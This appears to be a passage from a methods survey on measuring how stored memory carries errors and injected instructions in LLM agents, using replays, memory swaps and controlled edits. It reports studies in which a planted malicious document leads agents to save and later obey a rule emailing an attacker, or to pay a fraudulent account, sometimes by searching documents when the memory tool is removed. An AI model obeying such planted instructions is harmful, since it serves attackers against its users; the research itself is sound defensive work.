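1. Save the agent's complete state before the notice arrives, including its memory, folder, mailbox and open conversations.
2. From that state, run the agent up to the payment session twice, once with the clean notice and once with the corrupted one. Save the final state of each run.
3. Make four starting points by combining each memory store with each version of everything else. In the two unmixed cases, take the store out and put it back, so that all four go through the same handling.
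4. Give all four the same payment request and record whether the agent pays a wrong account.
5. Repeat from step 2 with new random draws, and repeat the whole procedure with other suppliers and requests.
6. Calculate the four rates and the effects from them. Compare the two unmixed rates with those of ordinary runs that nobody interrupted.

The last comparison checks the method. If an agent with its own memory put back behaves differently from one left alone, the act of replacing memory itself affects behavior. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* describes a similar check for medicine, in which patients who receive the treatment's two components separately should fare the same as patients who receive the original treatment.

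It's easy to miss part of the state when saving it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this in a simulated environment where tool calls fail at random, with a fixed script in place of the language model. They saved 24 states and restored five copies of each. Copies of the same state always behaved identically, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 when 20% failed. The saved files matched exactly but omitted the current position in the sequence of random numbers. Saving that position too removed every difference.

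When Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored a database in a second environment by copying its file, the software kept using a cached version and reported no error. Comparing restored copies with one another would have missed this fault, so a restored run has to be compared with the original. An operator who swaps an agent's memory files could make the same mistake and wrongly conclude that memory has no effect. Asking the agent to retrieve something that only the new store contains would help check that the swap worked.

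The differences never changed the final score in their tests. An operator who only compares rates doesn't need exact replay, as long as the restored runs produce each outcome as often as uninterrupted runs would. Exact replay may also be impossible when another company hosts the model. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated identical requests to one such model with the same random seed, none of the four pairs of answers they could compare matched.

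A faithful copy of a run does not guarantee a good experiment either. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) cautions that forking a run from a saved state does not by itself establish causation, and that researchers must still report their control assumptions, repeats and possible confounders.

### How many runs it takes

To detect a difference $d$ between two cells with rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the usual approximation for the number of independent runs per cell is

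$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{d^2}$

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% *power*). Detecting a 10-point difference near 50% therefore takes about 390 runs per cell.

An interaction involves all four cells, so its formula has four such terms in the numerator. Detecting a 10-point interaction near 50% takes about 780 runs per cell, or 3,100 in total. That is twice as many per cell as for the simple difference, and four times as many overall. *Utilising high-dimensional data in randomised clinical trials* (2023) derives the same factor of four as a minimum for trials that test whether a drug works better in one group of patients than in another. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) reviews decades of argument over trials too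 small to detect the interactions they had to rule out.

Some effects can take far more runs to detect than others in the same experiment. In the supplier example, detecting the 10-point direct effect would take only about 100 runs per cell, because rates of 2% and 12% vary less from sample to sample than rates near 50%. Detecting the interaction of −5 points would take about 1,950 runs per cell.

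Testing several effects at once also increases the sample size needed. *Analysis and sample-size determination for $2^K$ audit experiments with binary response* (2025) includes an example of an experiment with two factors and a yes-or-no outcome. A total sample of 720 was enough to detect both main effects and the interaction when each test had its own error limit. Limiting the risk of any false alarm across all three tests raised the required sample to 1,056.

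These figures assume independent runs. An operator could save money by writing one pair of memories and running the payment session hundreds of times from each, but the results would apply only to those two memories. Pakhomov and Nijkamp account for this dependence between runs in a study they have planned but not run. It would use 288 saved states from 144 tasks, with three repeats per condition. They estimate that these 864 runs would provide as much information as 400 to 550 independent ones, enough to detect a difference of 8 to 10 points. In an earlier draft they gave a figure of 4 to 5 points, which they withdrew because it didn't follow from their formula.

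Very small experiments can easily give the wrong result. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared coding agents by averaging three runs of each, and found that the weaker combination of agent and model scored higher in 28% to 44% of the possible draws. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) needs only about nine runs per agent to detect a 2-point improvement, but each of those runs produces a benchmark score averaged over many tasks, so it is not comparable to a single payment session.

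### An error in the third turn

Xiao and colleagues carried out the most complete experiment of this kind, using conversations instead of payments. In their causal graph, each response depends on the current question and memory. Memory depends on the previous memory, question and response, and each question depends on the previous response. The graph has no arrow directly from one response to the next.

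Their 144 conversations had 15 turns each and covered six kinds of information about the user in equal numbers: constraints, decisions, plans, preferences, profile facts and routines. At turn 3, they replaced the assistant's response with either a correct or a wrong one. The two versions differed only in a single fact, as far as possible. The researchers gave one version to the program that updates memory and one to a language model playing the user, which produced four trajectories:

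| Trajectory | Version given to the memory updater | Version given to the simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Correct | Correct |
| Memory only | Wrong | Correct |
| Question only | Correct | Wrong |
| Both | Wrong | Wrong |

The conversations then continued for 12 more turns. The assistants were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and OLMo3-7B-Instruct. The main memory design, modelled on the MemoryBank system, rewrote a single memory state after every turn. An alternative stored each exchange as a separate entry and retrieved the three whose wording best matched the question. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, played the user, wrote the pairs of responses and judged whether later text contained the error.

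Xiao and colleagues measured the error in four ways. The table gives the total effect at the first turn after the error, found by comparing the "both" trajectory with the clean one.

| Outcome | What it measures | Qwen2.5 | OLMo3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural response | Whether the assistant's ordinary reply states or relies on the error | 0.584 | 0.642 |
| Memory state | Whether memory contains the error | 1.0 | 1.0 |
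| Direct probe | Whether the assistant repeats the error when asked about the fact | 0.944 | 0.767 |
| Preference | How strongly the model favours the wrong answer over the right one, in bits per token | 2.726 | 1.646 |

The preference score for a probe question $q$ and memory $M$ is

$Y_P = \frac{1}{\ln 2}\left[\frac{\log P(a_{err} \mid q, M)}{|a_{err}|} - \frac{\log P(a_{cor} \mid q, M)}{|a_{cor}|}\right]$

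where $a_{err}$ and $a_{cor}$ are the wrong and right answers and $|a|$ is the length of an answer in tokens. A shift of 2.726 bits makes the wrong answer about 6.6 times more likely per token, relative to the right one.

By the twelfth turn, the total effect on natural responses had fallen to 0.040 for Qwen2.5 and 0.067 for OLMo3, which are net differences of 5 conversations out of 125 and 8 out of 120. The error lasted longer in memory and in answers to direct probes, partly because conversations change subject, and an assistant that still has the wrong fact in memory won't repeat it if the subject doesn't come up. Similarly, an agent could keep a wrong account number in memory that does no harm until the next invoice arrives.

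The memory route had the larger effect on memory, probes and preference. The question route was weaker and depended more on whether later questions returned to the subject. The interaction was mostly negative or near zero, which is consistent with the two routes overlapping. But each conversation ran only once per trajectory. By the formula above, 125 independent runs per cell with rates near 50% would reliably detect only interactions of about 25 points or more, though starting all four trajectories from the same history should help detect smaller ones.

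Errors about preferences lasted longest in Qwen2.5, mainly through memory, while errors about plans lasted longest in OLMo3, through both memory and later questions. Each model had at most 24 conversations for each kind of information, so these rankings could easily change in a larger sample.

The two memory designs differed more clearly. In the MemoryBank design, the share of memories containing the error fell steadily as the system rewrote them. It stayed high in the design that keeps each exchange as its own entry, but that is close to inevitable. The comparison covered only the contents of memory, so it doesn't show which design led to more wrong answers.

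### Checking the judge

A language model had scored the results, so Xiao and colleagues had a second model, GLM-5.2, rejudge all 35,280 yes-or-no outcomes. It agreed with the first judge 91.9% of the time. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when two judges always agree, was 0.709. The memory route remained stronger, all 72 estimates of the total effect kept their direction, and the curves over time correlated at 0.975 to 0.996.

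GPT-5.5 also judged a sample of 900 outcomes. It agreed with GLM-5.2 on 96.1% of them (kappa 0.805) but with the original judge on only 89.3% (kappa 0.591). GLM-5.2 also found fewer errors than the original judge. The original judge therefore probably counted too many errors, which makes the absolute error rates less reliable than the shape of the curves and the order of the routes.

### Only stored errors counted

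Xiao and colleagues kept a conversation only if the wrong response put the error into memory and the correct response left memory clean. This left 125 of the 144 conversations for Qwen2.5 and 120 for OLMo3. This selection guarantees the effect of 1.0 on memory at the first turn, so that effect doesn't measure how readily these systems store errors.

The selection is legitimate. *Conditional separable effects* (2020) defines effects only for subjects who experience a given intermediate event, such as surviving long enough for doctors to measure their quality of life. According to *Translating questions to estimands in randomized clinical trials with intercurrent events* (2021), this requires that the component whose effect we want does not influence the event. The question route meets this requirement because the version given to the simulated user cannot change the memory update that the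 selection depends on. The researchers also ran both memory updates for every conversation, so they could see directly which conversations belonged in the group, a check that is impossible with patients.

But the selection favours the memory route over the question route, because only the memory route needs a successful write. If the error had no effect in the excluded conversations, the first-turn effect on natural responses across all 144 would be 0.51 for Qwen2.5 instead of 0.584. The correction would be much larger for a system that stores errors less often. If an agent stored 34% of errors, as OpenClaw did with malicious instructions, and the rest had no effect through memory, its average memory effect would be about a third of the effect among stored errors.

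### Where the error entered and what carried it later

After turn 3, the error can cross from one route to the other. In the question-only trajectory, the user may ask something that assumes the wrong fact, the assistant may accept it, and the memory updater may then store the exchange. Memory now contains the error, but the analysis still counts any later harm as an effect of the question. The reverse happens when a wrong memory leads to a wrong answer, which then shapes the next question.

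The preference score is calculated only from the current memory and the probe question, which is the same in all four trajectories. Any effect of the question route on this score must therefore have passed through memory. The question route's effect on the memory state also passes through memory, by definition.

Xiao and colleagues describe their estimates as effects of the route by which the error first entered. An operator can use these estimates to help decide whether to screen what the agent saves or to warn users about doubtful answers. But the estimates don't measure how much of the harm at turn 12 depends on what is in memory at turn 11. To measure that, a researcher would have to run the clean and corrupted conversations to turn 11 and then swap their memories.

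The repair experiment comes close to such a swap. At the third turn after the error, the researchers restored the memory, the dialogue or both to a clean state. They then measured how much more often the assistant gave the wrong answer to direct probes than it did in the clean trajectory, averaged over the remaining turns:

| | Dialogue left corrupted | Dialogue restored |
|---|---|---|
| Memory left corrupted | 0.178 | 0.129 |
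| Memory restored | 0.053 | 0.003 |

These are the four cells of a mediation analysis, with memory at the time of the repair as the mediator. The reductions given earlier (27.5% for the dialogue, 70.2% for memory and 98.3% for both) come from these cells. The effect through memory is 0.125 with a corrupted dialogue and 0.126 with a clean one, which is 71% and 72% of the removable error. The interaction is only −0.001.

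Restoring both the memory and the dialogue returns the conversation to its clean state, so almost no error should remain. The 98.3% is therefore better evidence that the researchers had restored everything relevant than that the repair works well. The experiment also covered only Qwen2.5 with the MemoryBank design. Among conversations held out from the analysis, those with a larger question effect benefited more from restoring the dialogue, but the correlation was modest (0.335, 95% interval 0.158 to 0.493).

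The researchers could restore a clean memory because they had run the same conversation without the error. An operator who finds a wrong account number three weeks later has no such copy, and a backup from before the error would lack everything the agent has learned since.

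## Removing or editing memory and replaying the run

An operator with no clean memory to swap in can still change the agent's current memory, repeat the payment request and see whether the agent pays the wrong account again. Four changes are common: switching off the whole memory, removing the tool that reads it, keeping the tool but making it return nothing, and correcting the one wrong fact.

All four prevent the number in the note from affecting the payment. Each also changes something else about the agent's situation, so a replay measures the combined effect.

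| Intervention | What it changes besides the wrong number | What a replay can show |
|---|---|---|
| Switch memory off | Removes every other entry, including useful ones | Whether the behaviour depends on memory at all |
| Remove the reading tool | Changes the list of tools and may send the agent elsewhere for the information | What the agent does when it knows it cannot read its notes |
| Return an empty result | Implies that nobody ever stored anything | What the agent does when it believes it has no note |
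| Edit one fact | Changes the wording of one entry, and perhaps its length or date | What that fact contributes while everything else stays as it is |

### Switching memory off

Liu and Ding (2026), in *What to Admit and How to Present*, tested an assistant whose stored memories sometimes contradicted the evidence supplied with a question. When the memories went into the context word for word, they misled the assistant in 91.7% of cases. With memory off, the figure was 0%, which is almost guaranteed because there were no memories to mislead it. Liu and Ding point out that this shows the errors depended on memory but not which content was responsible, because switching memory off also removed everything useful. On a task that required applying the user's stored preferences, accuracy fell from 66.3% to 1.0% with memory off.

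A narrower comparison covered 200 requests where the assistant might wrongly bring in memories from an unrelated part of the user's life. Both versions of the assistant used the same notes about each memory, the same instructions and the same judge. The only difference was that one version left out memories with a low score for relevant influence. Failures fell from 42.5% to 25.0%, so the choice of memories mattered. But several memories could be left out at once, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of any single memory. The assistant improved on 59 requests but did worse on 24. Each version ran only once per request, so those 24 could be due to chance or to the loss of a useful memory.

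Removing entries also shortens the context, which could change the answer by itself. Liu and Ding controlled for this in another test by giving every version the same number of memory items. On factual questions, the assistant failed 23.3% of the time with items chosen by their method, 31.7% with items chosen at random, and 44.3% with items chosen by relevance ranking. An operator who deletes three suspect notes could likewise compare the result with the result of deleting three others at random.

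Only the edit can estimate the effect of a correct note, because the first three interventions leave the agent without an account number. In the supplier example, a correct note prevented more wrong payments than deletion did.

Editing the bad note doesn't undo what the agent has already done with it. If the agent has saved a draft payment with the wrong number, the replay starts with a correct note and a wrong draft. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe this kind of experiment as targeting a controlled direct effect of what the agent is shown, given the world as it now is. They warn that a repaired history and a damaged world may never occur together naturally. To measure the total effect, the operator has to go back to a point before the error or repair the draft as well.

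### How removing a tool opened another route

Leong tested most of these interventions side by side on two OpenAI models. The agent had all its tools in the earlier sessions, when it read the malicious document and saved to memory. The final session took one of eight forms. The table shows how often the agent emailed the attacker.

| Final session | GPT-5.1 | GPT-4.1-mini | Collected (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
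| Memory readable | 100% | 100% | September |
| Reading tool removed | 74.7% | 0% | July |
| Reading tool and list of entry names removed | 45.0% | 17.2% | July |
| Reading tool present but returns nothing | 0% | 0% | July |
| Memory readable, with a label calling it unvalidated | 100% | 100% | September |
| Memory readable, with a system prompt forbidding its use for email rules | 0% | 100% | September |
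| Reading tool and document search removed | 0% | 0% | July |
| Reading tool, list and document search removed | 0% | 0% | July |

GPT-5.1 got nothing from memory in either the second or the fourth row, yet it misbehaved in 74.7% of runs when the researcher removed the memory tool and in none when the tool returned nothing. Measured against the first row, removing the tool eliminates about 25% of the harm, while having it return nothing eliminates 100%.

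The tool logs show that the gap arose because the agent could search the document collection throughout but did so only when the reading tool was removed. In all 74 runs where GPT-5.1 misbehaved without the tool, it searched the collection during the final session and found the original text again. When the tool was present but returned nothing, neither model searched the documents in any of 295 runs. No successful attack with readable memory involved a search either.

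The 74.7% is therefore a poor estimate of the direct effect in an agent whose memory works normally, because it measures how the agent behaves when a tool is missing. The consistency assumption fails because $Y(1, m)$ has no single value when $m$ means "no readable note". The outcome depends on how the researcher produced that state.

Leong calls the study causal mediation but says that it doesn't estimate formal direct and indirect effects. These runs alone couldn't separate the two effects, because all eight conditions included the malicious document and separating them also requires runs with a clean one. The September runs also set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its next word, to zero, while the July runs left it at the default. The fall from 100% to 74.7% therefore compares runs made two months apart under different settings, and Leong treats only its direction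 as meaningful. The comparison between 74.7% and 0% is more reliable because both figures come from July.

The choice of intervention depends on which repair the operator is considering. Removing the tool imitates an agent that has lost access to its memory. Returning nothing is closer to deleting the note, except that a real deletion would also remove the entry's name from the list. That difference may matter. In Leong's tests, Qwen-3-32B with its reasoning mode on misbehaved in 40 of 40 runs when the tool returned nothing. It reasoned that the entry existed but its value was unavailable, and went to the documents. It misbehaved in none of the runs with the tool removed. This is the reverse of the GPT-5.1 result, but Leong never repeated these Qwen runs, and related runs with reasoning off gave different results when repeated.

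The same intervention can also affect one model differently in different tests. In another of Leong's tests, GPT-5.1 did not misbehave in any of 10 runs without the reading tool. That test removed the tool from every session instead of only the last, and its final request lacked a sentence telling the agent not to ask for clarification. Leong did not determine which difference mattered.

Removing the reading tool from every session can also affect what an agent saves. In tests on models hosted by Amazon, five of six models mostly stopped saving the malicious rule when the reading tool was missing, and four of those five never saved it. Their low rates of misbehaviour are weak evidence about the effect of reading, because they had little to read. An operator who wants to study how memory affects a payment should therefore intervene after the agent has written its notes.

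### A bug that reversed the conclusion

In October 2026, Leong revised the paper and, because of a programming error, withdrew the conclusion that removing the reading tool made GPT-5.1 more dangerous. The earlier version had reported misbehaviour in 0.9% of runs (1 in 108) with memory readable and 74.7% without the tool.

Ten scripts passed an extra argument to the memory tool, shifting the others by one place. The tool saved each entry's name as its content and put the content in a field that the database ignored, so the agent got back a single word whenever it read its memory. Leong later ran the same script with and without the error on the same day. GPT-5.1 misbehaved in 0 of 10 runs with the error and 10 of 10 without it.

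Leong repeated the three conditions in which the agent reads real content from memory, but the five July rows still come from runs with the faulty tool. The agent could not read the stored content in any of those five, so the error probably matters less there. Still, an agent that listed its entries saw a meaningless placeholder instead of a descriptive name, which could have affected what it did next.

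In the faulty runs, GPT-5.1 misbehaved three quarters of the time when the tool was missing, but almost never when its memory returned a useless word and never when its memory returned nothing. Lack of information was evidently not enough to make it turn to the documents.

Leong's plan included a rule that could have exposed the error: replace any model that misbehaved in fewer than 10% of baseline runs. Both models fell below 10%, and Leong replaced neither. If a baseline doesn't show the expected effect, the model may be resistant or the experiment may be broken. Reading back one stored entry would have distinguished the two, and Leong now does this after the first session of every run in the main comparison of models.

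### Planting one error and restoring one fact

Editing a single fact avoids most of these side effects. Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) carried out the most careful experiment of this kind in *MemDoctor*. They studied an assistant that remembers long conversations containing text and images, and planted errors at the stages where it writes, merges and retrieves records.

Each test took a question that the assistant had answered correctly and made one of several changes to the records that held the answer. These changes included an *omission*, which removes the needed fact, and a *distortion*, which replaces it with a plausible false value. The assistant then processed the rest of the conversation with the altered memory, performing all later merges, and answered the question again.

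An edit counted only if the question could be answered from the original records but not from the edited ones. For a distortion, the edited records had to produce the planted value instead. Other questions about the same part of the conversation had to remain answerable, and the edited record had to read like an ordinary one, without remarks that something was missing or unknown.

Each error had a matching *control edit*, which reversed the order of sentences in the same records but kept every fact. Sentences that began with words such as "she" or "then" stayed attached to the one before, so that the meaning survived. The effect of an error is the difference in correct answers between the two versions:

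$P_{\varepsilon} = \frac{1}{|Q_0|} \sum_{q \in Q_0} \left[c(\hat{a}_q^{\,n}) - c(\hat{a}_q^{\,\varepsilon})\right]$

Here $Q_0$ is the set of questions the assistant answered correctly before any edit, $\hat{a}_q^{\,n}$ is its answer to question $q$ after the control edit, and $\hat{a}_q^{\,\varepsilon}$ is its answer after the error. The function $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

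| Planted error | Cases | Wrong after the error | Wrong after the control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | 133 | 45% | 2% | 43 points |
| Omission | 130 | 28% | 3% | 25 points |
| Loss during a merge | 11 | 45% | 0% | 45 points |
| Distracting records retrieved | 320 | 8% | 8% | 0 points |

A false value was more harmful than a missing one. Distortions remained in memory at the end of the conversation in 80% of cases, compared with 65% for omissions. The assistant quoted an affected record in 97% of the wrong answers that followed a distortion. The figure for merges is based on only 11 cases, and its 95% interval is 17 to 80 points.

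The last row shows why the control is needed. When Jiang and colleagues moved two irrelevant but similar records to the top of the search results, the assistant got 8% of questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly. Moving the two least similar records to the top, as a control, produced the same 8%. Without the control, the first result would look like a small harmful effect.

Distorting a fact in the assistant's memory raised the failure rate by 68 points over the control when no other record or image held the correct fact, but by only 10 points when one did. The overall increase of 43 points is an average of these two, weighted by the 75 cases of the first kind and 58 of the second, so it would have been smaller if more facts had been duplicated in memory.

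If memory holds a second copy of an error, that copy can hide the effect of correcting the first. Deleting entries one at a time has the same problem. Leong found four models that saved the malicious document under more than one name in nearly every run without a defence. An operator should therefore search the whole store for the wrong number before concluding that correcting a note had no effect.

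Jiang and colleagues then examined 267 answers that had become wrong. They restored only the planted fact in the final memory and asked the question again. They also repeated the question with the clean and the corrupted memory to see whether the answer changed by chance. Restoring the fact reversed 209 of the errors, and 3 remained wrong. The other 55, about a fifth, were chance changes or also occurred after the control edit, so the planted fact did not cause them. The 267 seem to include failures from altered search results, since the counts for all the error types add up to roughly that number. The proportion could therefore be different for edits to stored text alone.

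These results come from errors that passed strict checks and were planted one at a time, tested on questions the assistant could otherwise answer. They show how much harm a clear-cut error does once it is in memory, but not how often an assistant makes such errors by itself. They also cover only question answering. An agent making a payment has more chances to notice a false value, for example by comparing it with an earlier invoice, and more places to find it again.

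### Choosing a control edit

A control should follow the same procedure as the real edit and differ only in the thing being tested. The simplest control removes the note and puts it back unchanged. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) applied this to robots, replacing a robot's record of recent events with either its own record or one from an episode with the opposite target. Putting back the robot's own record exactly reproduced its saved actions and the object's movement, so the replacement procedure itself had no effect.

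When the memory is text, the operator also needs to know how sensitive the agent is to wording. Suppose the agent pays a wrong account in 55% of replays with its memory unchanged, and also in 55% when the operator takes the note out and puts it back. The rate falls to 49% when the operator reorders the note's sentences and to 12% when the operator corrects the account number. The correction then accounts for a drop of 37 points, not 43, because reordering the sentences already prevents some wrong payments.

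Reordering sentences is safer than rephrasing them. Rephrasing can easily make a note sound more or less certain, and Leong's data suggest that agents treat a note that asks for verification differently from a plain instruction. The corrected note also shouldn't contain extra hints. If the operator writes "corrected after fraud report" next to the new number, the agent may become more careful about the whole payment. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, guarded against a similar problem in a benchmark where one model repairs another's failed run by replacing a single action. They discarded free text from the replacement so that it couldn't include advice.

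A note's labels also affect how a model treats its content. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues that moved identical wrong claims from a model's own reasoning to a message from a user, a tool or memory. This raised the rate at which the model explicitly corrected the claims by 23 to 93 percentage points. An edited note should therefore keep its original author, date and source, unless the operator wants to test their effect.

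The operator could also alter an irrelevant detail of the same kind, such as the supplier's telephone number, to test whether changing *any* fact would have had the same result, which reordering cannot show. If the agent then also stops paying the wrong account, the correction to the account number probably did not cause the earlier change in behavior.

### Why one replay is not enough

Suppose an agent pays a wrong account 55% of the time, whether its memory contains the bad note or the corrected one. If the operator replays the request once with each version, there is a 25% chance ($0.55 \times 0.45$) that the agent pays a wrong account with the bad note and the right one with the corrected note. The correction would then appear to have worked, even though it had no effect. With five replays of each version, the chance that the agent pays a wrong account in all five bad-note replays and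 the right one in all five corrected replays is about 1 in 1,100.

Canale and Soulis restored the failed run to the moment before the chosen step, made the replacement and let the agent continue five times. They did the same with the agent's original action as a placebo. The score is the success rate with the replacement minus the rate with the placebo, which removes any success the agent would have had simply from a second attempt.

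Canale and Soulis also measured how many runs were too unstable to use. They started with 78 failures on tasks that the agent had failed in at least two of three attempts, and replayed the agent's own action five times. In 16 of the 78, the agent succeeded in at least two replays without any help. Among 65 recorded successes, the agent failed at least twice in 24. They excluded all 40 of these runs. That makes sense for a benchmark, but an operator investigating a wrong payment can't discard the case because it is unstable, and has to run more replays and report the change in the failure rate.

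The measured outcome should be the behaviour that matters, because almost any memory edit will change the agent's exact words. In one example from the robot study, changing memory altered the path of the robot's movement but not its choice of target.

### What a fixed seed can and cannot do

A language model picks each token at random from a set of likely ones. A *seed* is a number that fixes the sequence of random choices, so in principle the same request with the same seed gives the same answer. That would make seeds useful for replay, because any difference between two runs would have to come from the edit.

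Hosted models often can't replay a run exactly, even with the same seed. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls the random choice of tokens but not small numerical differences in the calculation. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the batch size can affect the order in which it adds numbers. The rounding then differs slightly, which is sometimes enough to change the next token, even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most likely token. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites tests in which a model's accuracy at temperature zero varied by more than ten percentage points between repeats.

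Software can keep a model's output from varying between identical runs. Thinking Machines Lab wrote software whose results do not depend on batch size and got identical output in 1,000 runs of a small model. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the software reduced throughput by about 61.5%. An operator who runs the model on private hardware can also get repeatable output without it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp reproduced all 34 calls they repeated on a server they controlled.

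Even if a seed reproduces the original run exactly, the random choices in the original and edited runs correspond only until their texts diverge. If the corrected note leads the agent to make one extra tool call, every later draw from a shared random sequence shifts by one place, and a simulated payment service might fail in one run but not the other. Giving the model and each simulated tool separate random sequences reduces this problem.

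A fixed seed can also make weak evidence look strong. Leong ran the open-weight models at temperature zero, and in nearly every group of 40 runs, all 40 had the same outcome. Leong accepts that the 5,040 runs are closer to nine independent observations, one for each model. Identical runs also don't measure how close a model is to doing the opposite. In April, QwQ-32B never sent the email in 40 runs. In June, with the same weights, software version and settings on the same machine, it sent the email in all 10 runs. The first difference that mattered was a single token in the third session, which changed the name of a stored entry.

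An operator can use the same seed for the edited and control versions of a replay to reduce noise, but should then repeat the pair with many different seeds. Restarting the software between batches also helps, as does alternating the two versions so that an unannounced model update affects both equally.

### Checking that the intervention worked

After editing the memory, the operator should read it through the agent's own tool, because the agent may be using a cached copy. The operator should also check the replay log to confirm that the agent retrieved the edited text.

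A check of saved state cannot catch a change in something that was never saved. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested their check by deliberately changing one field in a saved state, and it caught all 45 such changes. They still missed the position in the sequence of random numbers because they had never saved it.

The two versions should also behave alike until the intervention takes effect. Leong tested a filter that leaves the reading tool in place but removes unauthorised addresses and forwarding instructions from what it returns. For one version of GLM-4.7-Flash, the filter seemed to cut misbehaviour from 100% to 0%. But the agent had saved four entries in the first session without the filter and only one with it, although the filter does nothing until the agent reads its memory. Something else had already made the two groups differ, possibly an extra tool that appeared on the agent's list whenever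 the filter was on. Leong made no claim about that model. For three others, whose behaviour was stable, the filter reduced misbehaviour from 100% to 0% in 40 runs per version.

The other routes by which malicious text can reach the agent also need checking. In one of Leong's earlier tests, the agent never misbehaved in 46 runs without the reading tool, but the document collection was empty, so the result could not show whether the agent would go back to the malicious document. Leong repeated the test with the document in place, and the agent misbehaved in none of 40 runs. In 1,480 of the 2,520 attack runs in the main experiment, the agent met the malicious text again when it searched the documents during a session between the first and the last, so memory was not the only thing that could have carried the text forward.

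Finally, the test is informative only if the agent can still do its task. With the reading tool removed, Qwen-2.5-72B did not attempt the requested email in any of 40 final sessions. The output of the tool that lists entries included an instruction to call the missing tool, and the model stopped there. Two other models invented harmless forwarding rules and followed those. All three had a misbehaviour rate of 0%, though none had recognised the malicious rule as such. For the supplier's invoice, an operator should therefore count correct payments as well as wrong ones, because an agent that has stopped paying anyone will also make no wrong payments.

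## When the mediator is a summary written by a language model

Correcting a wrong fact is simple when the note nearly copies what the agent read. Many agents instead keep a *learned summary*, an entry that a language model wrote by condensing or merging earlier text. The supplier's account number may appear in a paragraph that also covers payment terms and an old dispute, and the agent may have rewritten that paragraph a dozen times since the notice arrived.

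The definitions of direct and indirect effects still apply. But the analyst has to specify the summary's actual state and the state it would have been in if the notice had been clean, and both are harder to establish for a paragraph of free text than for a stored number.

### An order, a doubt and a warning under one label

A label such as "contains the wrong account number" violates consistency if it covers summaries that the agent treats differently. Summaries with this label could contain an order to use the new account, a request to confirm it first, or a warning that the notice looks fraudulent.

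The difference in behaviour can be very large. In the follow-up where the user supplied the content and asked the agent to send it, Leong classified what each run had stored in the first session. For two of the models, the wording of this record varied between runs. The table shows how many runs with each kind of record sent email to the attacker.

| What memory held after the first session | GPT-5.6-sol | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
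|---|---|---|
| A plain directive to forward email | 5 of 5 | 6 of 12 |
| The rule with a request to verify it | 0 of 7 | No such runs |
| A security warning | No such runs | 0 of 1 |
| No record of the attacker's address | 0 of 8 | 0 of 7 |

Excluding GPT-5.4, 11 of the 17 runs that stored a plain directive misbehaved, and none of the other 23 did. GPT-5.4 stored a directive and misbehaved in all 20 of its runs, so it has no runs without a directive for comparison.

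An auditor who recorded only whether GPT-5.6-sol's memory contained the address would find misbehaviour in 5 of 12 runs, or 42%. No kind of note produced that rate. It is an average over the wordings $k$ that share the label:

$E[Y \mid A=1, m] = \sum_k P(k \mid A=1, m) \, E[Y \mid A=1, k]$

This average changes with the mix of wordings, even if the agent responds to each wording as before. If a new system prompt encouraged the agent to record its doubts, and plain directives fell to one note in ten, the rate for "address in memory" would drop from 42% to 10%.

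Leong calls the result an association because what the model stores is an outcome of the first session. The contrast between 11 of 17 and 0 of 23 is also less informative than it appears, because 15 of the 23 runs had no record of the address. Only the other eight provide evidence about wording. The records were sorted by keyword search, but Leong checked the labels and corrected one.

Even so, this is better evidence than the same pattern in ordinary logs would be. Leong wiped the conversation between sessions, so little besides the stored text could connect the wording in the first session with the email in the last. If the choice between a directive and a request for verification did not affect GPT-5.6-sol's behavior, a split of 5 of 5 against 0 of 7 would occur by chance about once in 800 times. Something else could still have affected both sessions, such as a change to the hosted model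 during the day.

The best remedy is to treat the full stored text as the mediator. In a replay, the operator can copy the text from one run to another without describing it. An auditor with only logs usually has to group wordings, and the groups should at least reflect differences that could affect the agent's behaviour, such as whether the note asks for confirmation. Replaying a few texts from each group would show whether texts in the same group lead to similar rates of misbehaviour.

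### The same experiences under different update schedules

An agent can update its memory after every session, once a week, or separately for each supplier. This choice can greatly change what the memory contains, though operators may regard it as a technical setting.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, kept an agent's experiences fixed and varied only the schedule on which a language model summarised them. The model summarised the whole pool in one pass, summarised each type of task separately, or updated the memory batch by batch, as an agent in use would. On simulated household tasks, the agent scored 17 to 38 percentage points lower with batch-by-batch updates than with a single pass.

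Their clearest test used 19 visual puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from examples. GPT-5.4 could solve all 19 without memory. The researchers then had it build a memory from correct solutions to the same puzzles. It still solved all 19 when it summarised the solutions in one pass, but only 10 after ten rounds of updating its memory after each puzzle.

Chance does not explain the drop, which also appeared in ten repeats on a larger set of 33 puzzles. Average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten. GPT-5.4 solved every puzzle in at least one of the ten runs without memory, but after one round of updates it failed 11 of the 33 in all ten runs.

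To find out which part of the update did the damage, Zhang and colleagues ran the same batches in the same order but restricted what the model could see or do:

| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing entries (the default) | 43.2% |
| Only add entries, with earlier summaries in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete entries, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Only add entries, with earlier summaries hidden | 70.0% |
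| Keep the raw records and write no summaries | 76.6% |

These figures don't clearly support Zhang and colleagues' claim that rewriting is the most damaging step. Limiting the model to adding entries recovers 6.8 points, and hiding the earlier summaries then recovers another 20. The order can't be switched, because a model can't rewrite entries it can't see. For a corrupted input, the 20 points are more worrying because they suggest that an old summary shapes new ones even when the agent never edits it. A wrong number could spread through memory in the same way.

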